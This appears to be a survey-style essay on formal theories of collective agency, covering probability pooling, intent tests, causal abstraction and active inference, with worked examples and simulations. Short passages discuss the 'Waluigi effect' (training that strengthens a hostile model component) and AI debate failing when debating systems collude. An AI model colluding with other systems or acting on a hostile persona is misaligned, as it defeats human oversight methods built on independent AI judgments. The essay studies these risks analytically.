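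The gain disappears if the friends like their second choices more. With (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the logarithmic pool is about (0.556, 0.222, 0.222), and both friends lose about 0.157. Most of the probability that leaves each friend's second choice goes to the option that friend likes least, and the rest goes to home, which the friend likes only slightly more than the second choice.

Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can never pool them in a way that benefits one without harming the other. The pooled probability always lies between theirs. If one gives an outcome 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, equal weights produce about 0.79, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Linear pooling fails with any number of outcomes, because an average of different distributions is more spread out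 than the distributions are on average, and this lowers utility when utility is the logarithm of probability.

With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every part better off. The proof uses an example like that of the two friends, in which all the parts are nearly certain of the same outcome and each has its own second choice. This works for any number of parts and any weights that do not give everything to one part. But if each part is nearly certain of a different outcome, no positive weights make them all better off.

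### Parts within parts

The pool meets the same-type requirement exactly. The whole is a probability distribution, like its parts, so it can be part of a larger whole. If we replace a part with several smaller parts that pool to it, and divide its weight among them, the larger whole stays the same. We can therefore treat a firm as one agent or as its departments and get the same result.

However, when a part gains from pooling, its own parts may not all gain. Suppose the first friend has two equally weighted sides. One hates concerts, at (0.916, 0.081, 0.002), and the other rather likes them, at (0.763, 0.068, 0.169). Their logarithmic pool gives the first friend's probabilities. When the two friends pool, the first gains 0.016, but the gap for the side that hates concerts falls from −0.106, its value when the first friend decides alone, to −0.139, because pooling doubles the chance of a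 concert.

Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every member of the original group gains. Kulveit wants a theory that can express facts of this kind, such as that a firm can benefit from an alliance that hurts one of its departments. The result also means that we have to decide how finely to divide the parts before we can check whether a whole is good for them.

The theory doesn't help with that decision, because it doesn't single out the divisions that pass Dennett's test. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent whose probabilities are all positive can be split into any number of different parts, so we could have divided the first friend over the cinema, or into fifty sides.

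### Is the welfare gap about welfare?

A positive gap means that the whole gives more probability to outcomes the part already considered probable. That can be a gain in welfare or only greater certainty. If the first friend stayed at home every evening, without a partner, the gap would be 0.27, about 17 times the gain from pooling. By this measure, nearly every agent would be better off if it were more single-minded.

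The proof about parts of parts relies on this feature. It pools an agent with a sharpened copy of itself, which has the same preferences but more extreme, and the original agent always gains. For example, if an agent at (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) joins a sharpened copy at about (0.658, 0.337, 0.005), the pool is about (0.595, 0.381, 0.024) and the original agent gains 0.127. A cult whose doctrine is a more extreme version of what a recruit already believed would therefore count as good for the recruit, which is nearly the opposite of what Kulveit needs from the cult example.

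The measure also doesn't separate prediction from desire. Someone who expects rain with probability 0.9 but hopes for sun would count as better off if rain became more likely. The general definitions avoid this by giving each agent a welfare function separate from its beliefs. Everyone can then gain even with only two outcomes, for example if two pessimists each expect the outcome that only the other wants. But the main results, including the impossibility with two outcomes, depend on setting welfare equal to log-probability.

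Under pooling, a part can gain by misreporting what it wants, the same weakness Ngo found in averages weighted by confidence. In the pair where both friends lost 0.157, suppose the first friend reports (0.55, 0.44, 0.01), almost ruling out concerts. The pool becomes about (0.658, 0.263, 0.079), and by the first friend's real preferences, the loss of 0.157 becomes a gain of 0.064. The theory assumes that the whole knows its parts' true distributions and takes the weights as given, so it leaves out the bargaining that made coalitional agency interesting.

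It also has no direct way to express goals about the parts. A firm could give high probability to the outcome "the employees are loyal", but nothing connects that outcome to the employees' own distributions, just as nothing connected a group's vote for loyalty to its members' attitudes. So it only partly meets the requirements of expressive power and intentionality, although it is mathematically the most complete of the attempts.

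### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. People have reported that training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. The theory treats a model as a pool of weighted components, and Luigi is a benevolent one. If training raises Luigi's weight without lowering that of any similar component, and the model's overall behaviour must stay almost unchanged, then at least one opposing component must gain weight to offset Luigi's increase. If training may change the model's behaviour more, the theorem no longer guarantees a stronger Waluigi.

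A second theorem shows that, to a first approximation, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone does for the same small amount of change to the model. Lee and colleagues caution that the components need not match any persona or circuit that people could identify in a real model. Every model can also be split into components in infinitely many ways, so an engineer using this remedy would first need another method to find the component to suppress.

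## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

We can also start from a group's behaviour and ask whether a single set of beliefs and goals would explain it. Vanessa Kosoy sketched such a test in reply to Kulveit. In her setup, an agent makes one decision, and the outcome depends on that decision and the state of the world. The decision shows intent if some belief and some utility function make it the unique best choice. The belief may be strange, and the agent may even believe that the state of the world depends on its decision.

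In Kosoy's example, two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose the toss. Suppose the first player wants the results to match and believes that the second will answer heads with tails, tails with heads, and a toss with a toss. Choosing heads or tails then never produces a match, while tossing produces a match half the time. Tossing is the unique best choice, so the first player shows intent. The second player does too, because it might want the results to differ and expect the first to copy every choice.

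The pair does not show intent. Two tosses give each of the four possible results a chance of one in four, so the pair's expected utility from tossing is the average of its utilities for those results. If it values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1, tossing is worth 2.5, and it would do better to choose the first result. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so tossing can't be the unique best choice; at most it ties with the others, when the pair values all four results equally. We could find a reason for each player to toss only because the other player was part of the outside world, about which a player can hold strange beliefs. Nothing lies outside the pair in this example, so we can't explain its tossing in the same way.

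If one player chooses heads outright and the other chooses tails, the pair passes the test for intent, since it may want that result. But two strangers in different cities who happened to make those choices would also pass, so a single decision is weak evidence of a group agent.

Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic and was not fully convinced that the hierarchical frame is important, but agreed that we need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A full version of the model would need infra-Bayesianism, which handles uncertainty that no single probability distribution can express, and an account of which computations the physical world contains. It might also need a measure of agency based on description length, which would bring the model closer to Dennett's test.

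The model treats any set of players in the same way, so it meets the same-type requirement, and it ascribes both beliefs and goals to each set. But those goals concern outcomes, which don't include the members' own beliefs and utilities, so a group in this model can't want its members to be more loyal.

### Agents that respond to change

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, look at how a system would respond if its circumstances changed. Their models have one layer of variables for what happens, such as a player's move or a payoff, and another for the mechanism behind each of these, such as the player's strategy or the rule that sets the payoff. A mechanism is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds rationally whatever the other mechanisms are. The main standard is best response, which means maximising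 expected utility given everyone else's strategy.

Under this definition, a stone is perfectly rational if it values every outcome equally, because anything it does is then a best response. This description is consistent with whatever the stone does, so it is useless for prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its strategy differs between at least two circumstances, which excludes the stone. This condition is not enough, because a system that changed its strategy for no reason would still count as non-trivial with a constant utility function. The utility function must also predict how the strategy will change.

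To test a group, we write a detailed model that contains every member and a simple model in which the group is one agent. We also need a way to translate variable values and interventions, which are changes made from outside, between the two models. Suppose a tax changes what citizens want. We can calculate the resulting pollution with the detailed model, or translate the tax into a change in what the country wants and calculate the pollution with the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same answer for every intervention we can translate. In a strong abstraction, every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to one in the detailed model.

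Members who want the same thing can still fail this test. In the game of High and Low, both players do best if both choose High, but if each plays the best response to the other's choice, they can also get stuck at Low. A single agent controlling both moves would always choose High, so such an agent is not an abstraction of the two players. If each player instead assumes the other will adapt to their choice, both choose High and the pair passes. Whether a group is one agent can therefore depend on how its members reason as well as what they want.

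Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that no strong abstraction can make a group a non-trivial agent if the members' strategies stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and if the simple model keeps all the information that feeds into the group's decision. Without the second condition, a fixed strategy could appear to change. Suppose a guard always opens the gate to staff and never to strangers. If the simple model records only that somebody arrived, an increase in the number of strangers will look like a change in the guard's strategy.

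The theorem implies that an ant colony, which Kulveit accepted as a probable agent, is not a non-trivial agent if its ants follow fixed rules and the simple model keeps everything they react to. Such ants can react to food and enemies, but their strategies never change. Including evolution in the model could restore the colony's agency, because the ants' rules change with their surroundings over many generations.

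Jørgensen and colleagues hope such results will help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate can fail if the systems collude and so act as one agent. But systems that learn by debating each other adapt their strategies, so this theorem does not cover them.

### The actor and the critic

Some AI systems that learn from rewards consist of a critic, which tries to predict the reward for each action accurately, and an actor, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at reward itself. The critic does just as well if every action fails, provided it predicted failure. Yet the whole system seems to pursue reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested treating the system as one agent but had not justified doing so.

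Suppose such a system picks routes for a delivery van. Route A is clear 20% of the time and route B 70%. The van has a 90% chance of arriving on time if the road is clear and a 10% chance if it is blocked. An accurate critic predicts an on-time probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If roadworks then cut B's chance of being clear to 10%, the prediction for B falls to 0.18 and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted punctual deliveries would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any such probabilities in a model with two actions and two states, and that the single agent is a strong abstraction of the pair.

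The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are already accurate, so it doesn't cover the period when the system is still learning. If someone tampered with the predictions to make route A look perfect, the actor would choose A even when B was better. The simple model can't represent that intervention because it has no critic. Kulveit wants to describe conflicts between the layers, but the simple model works here by leaving out one of the parts.

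### Countries that vote on pollution

In a simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether countries act as single agents when their citizens vote. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. Some local pollution benefits people, for example through industry, but the benefit tails off and everyone suffers from the total. The interventions lower *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

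The researchers compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make truthful reporting their best strategy, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictatorship, a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

In the simple model, each country is an agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, with its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Its best response to the world total is

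*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*

so only the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B* affect its behaviour. One observation of a country's pollution can't determine two ratios, so the researchers assumed that interventions change only the first. They generally estimated the second by changing preferences in the other countries and measuring how each country responded. A neural network then learned from 1,000 sampled interventions to predict the first ratio from the changes to citizens' preferences, and they tested the result on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution level that would occur without any intervention.

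| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The VCG result mainly checks the fitting procedure. A sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility, so an exact abstraction must exist. The median result is more informative because such a utility function was not guaranteed to fit. List and Pettit's court became inconsistent by voting on several connected questions, but these countries vote on a single number, which makes it easier for a majority to be consistent.

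Under random dictatorship, the model does worse than the baseline even though the researchers gave it some help. Drawing a dictator affects both a country's pollution and the world total, which would bias the usual estimate of the second ratio, so they used the average of the citizens' own ratios instead. But the baseline's error is also nearly four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that most of that error comes from the draw itself. The country is a perfectly consistent agent under any one dictator, but it has no utility function that lasts from one draw to the next. The score also penalises unpredictability itself, so a model that gave the right probability for every pollution level could satisfy the formal definition of an abstraction and still have a large error.

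This theory meets the same-type requirement, because a country and a citizen are both mechanisms that respond to a utility function, and one could likewise treat a continent as an agent made of countries. It handles beliefs less well. An agent that plays a best response acts as if it knew everyone's strategy, so the basic theory can't describe a firm that disagrees with its employees about the market.

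The theory also limits which goals a group can have about its members. Kulveit's example is a firm that wants more loyal employees. In these models, utility depends on what happens, not on the mechanisms behind it. A firm could therefore value its employees' answers to a loyalty survey, if the simple model includes those answers separately from the firm's own decisions. But the firm's utility can't refer directly to an employee's loyalty, because loyalty is a fact about which utility function the employee responds to.

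### Inferring what a group believes and wants

Active inference offers another test for group agents, which is whether the system has a boundary, or Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between its inside and outside must pass. Hallgren (2025), in *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, objects that such boundaries exist around cells, organs and whole organisms, so we cannot tell from a boundary which level is the agent. For a group, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) also requires that each member's inference run faster than the interactions between members, and that the group have a stable long-run pattern of behaviour. Even if a group met all these conditions, we might still know nothing about its beliefs or preferences.

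*As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from psychiatry research, where researchers fit a model of beliefs and preferences to a patient's choices, and applies it to a simulated group. The group repeatedly chose one of three slot machines. One gave the preferred result 80% of the time and the others 20%. A "sensory" member passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, who already knew these odds and voted on the next machine. An "active" member then picked the group's machine at random, with each machine's chance equal to its share of the votes.

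They estimated one number, action precision, which measures how reliably an agent picks the option its beliefs and preferences favour. When all members had the same precision, the group's precision matched theirs, as expected, since a group that follows vote shares reproduces the choices of identical voters. When the members' precision varied, the group's precision rose with their average, but less than proportionally.

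Changing the voting rule had a larger effect. When the option with the most votes always won, the group became much more precise than its members, especially when it was large. For example, if 100 people each choose the best of three machines half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, the best machine will get the most votes more than 99% of the time.

In the last experiment, members preferred different results, and the group's estimated precision fell sharply. From outside, a group whose members want opposite things resembles a careless agent. Waade and colleagues similarly note that an agent with no preferences would look much like one with very low precision. This ambiguity is a serious limitation for Kulveit's purposes, because he wants to distinguish an agent with conflicting parts from one that acts at random.

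Waade and colleagues use the same type of model, with beliefs and preferences, for the group and its members, and suggest that groups could in turn form larger groups. But they assumed this type of model suited the group and did not compare it with alternatives. The method therefore measures what kind of agent a group would be more than it tests whether the group is one. The group's preferences also cover only the results it gets from the slot machines, so it can't prefer that its members agree with one another or do well.

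It is also unclear how a group's goal relates to its members' goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated players who each chose actions to lower their own expected free energy, which is lower for actions that promise preferred results or useful information. The players started with Chicken, in which each does best by refusing to give way while the others yield. In groups of three, one player ended up refusing and two yielded, and the group's total expected free energy rose. The players then moved to a Stag Hunt, where hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or settle for something smaller and safer. When two hunters were enough to catch the stag, all three cooperated in all 50 trials. When all three were needed, none cooperated, although groups moved towards cooperation if they played the easier version for a while first.

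These groups were not minimising the sum of their members' expected free energies. Waade and colleagues leave open whether a group's free energy under its own model equals that sum, so the groups might still have been pursuing some other goal.

A group can also have something like beliefs that none of its members have. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) studied simulated fish that swim more slowly in darker water and follow simple rules for staying together. No fish estimates where the water gets darker. But if the fish on the left are slower than those on the right, darker water probably lies to the left, and Heins combined many such differences into one estimate for the whole school. In schools of 64, the estimated direction scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with the true direction and 0 means no relation. In schools of 256, it scored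 0.54, partly because the direction of darker water varied across the school. The estimates were also overconfident. In schools of 128, the squared errors of local estimates within the school were about three times as large as their uncertainty implied.

Heins calculated these estimates from the positions and speeds of the fish, so the results show that the school contains the information but not that the school uses it in this way. Heins describes the missing test, which starts with choosing a physical summary of the school to represent its belief. Letting the fish move and then summarising them should give the same result as summarising them first and then updating the belief by an approximate form of Bayes' rule. This closely resembles the two-route test for a causal abstraction, except that the simple model is now a belief changing over time.
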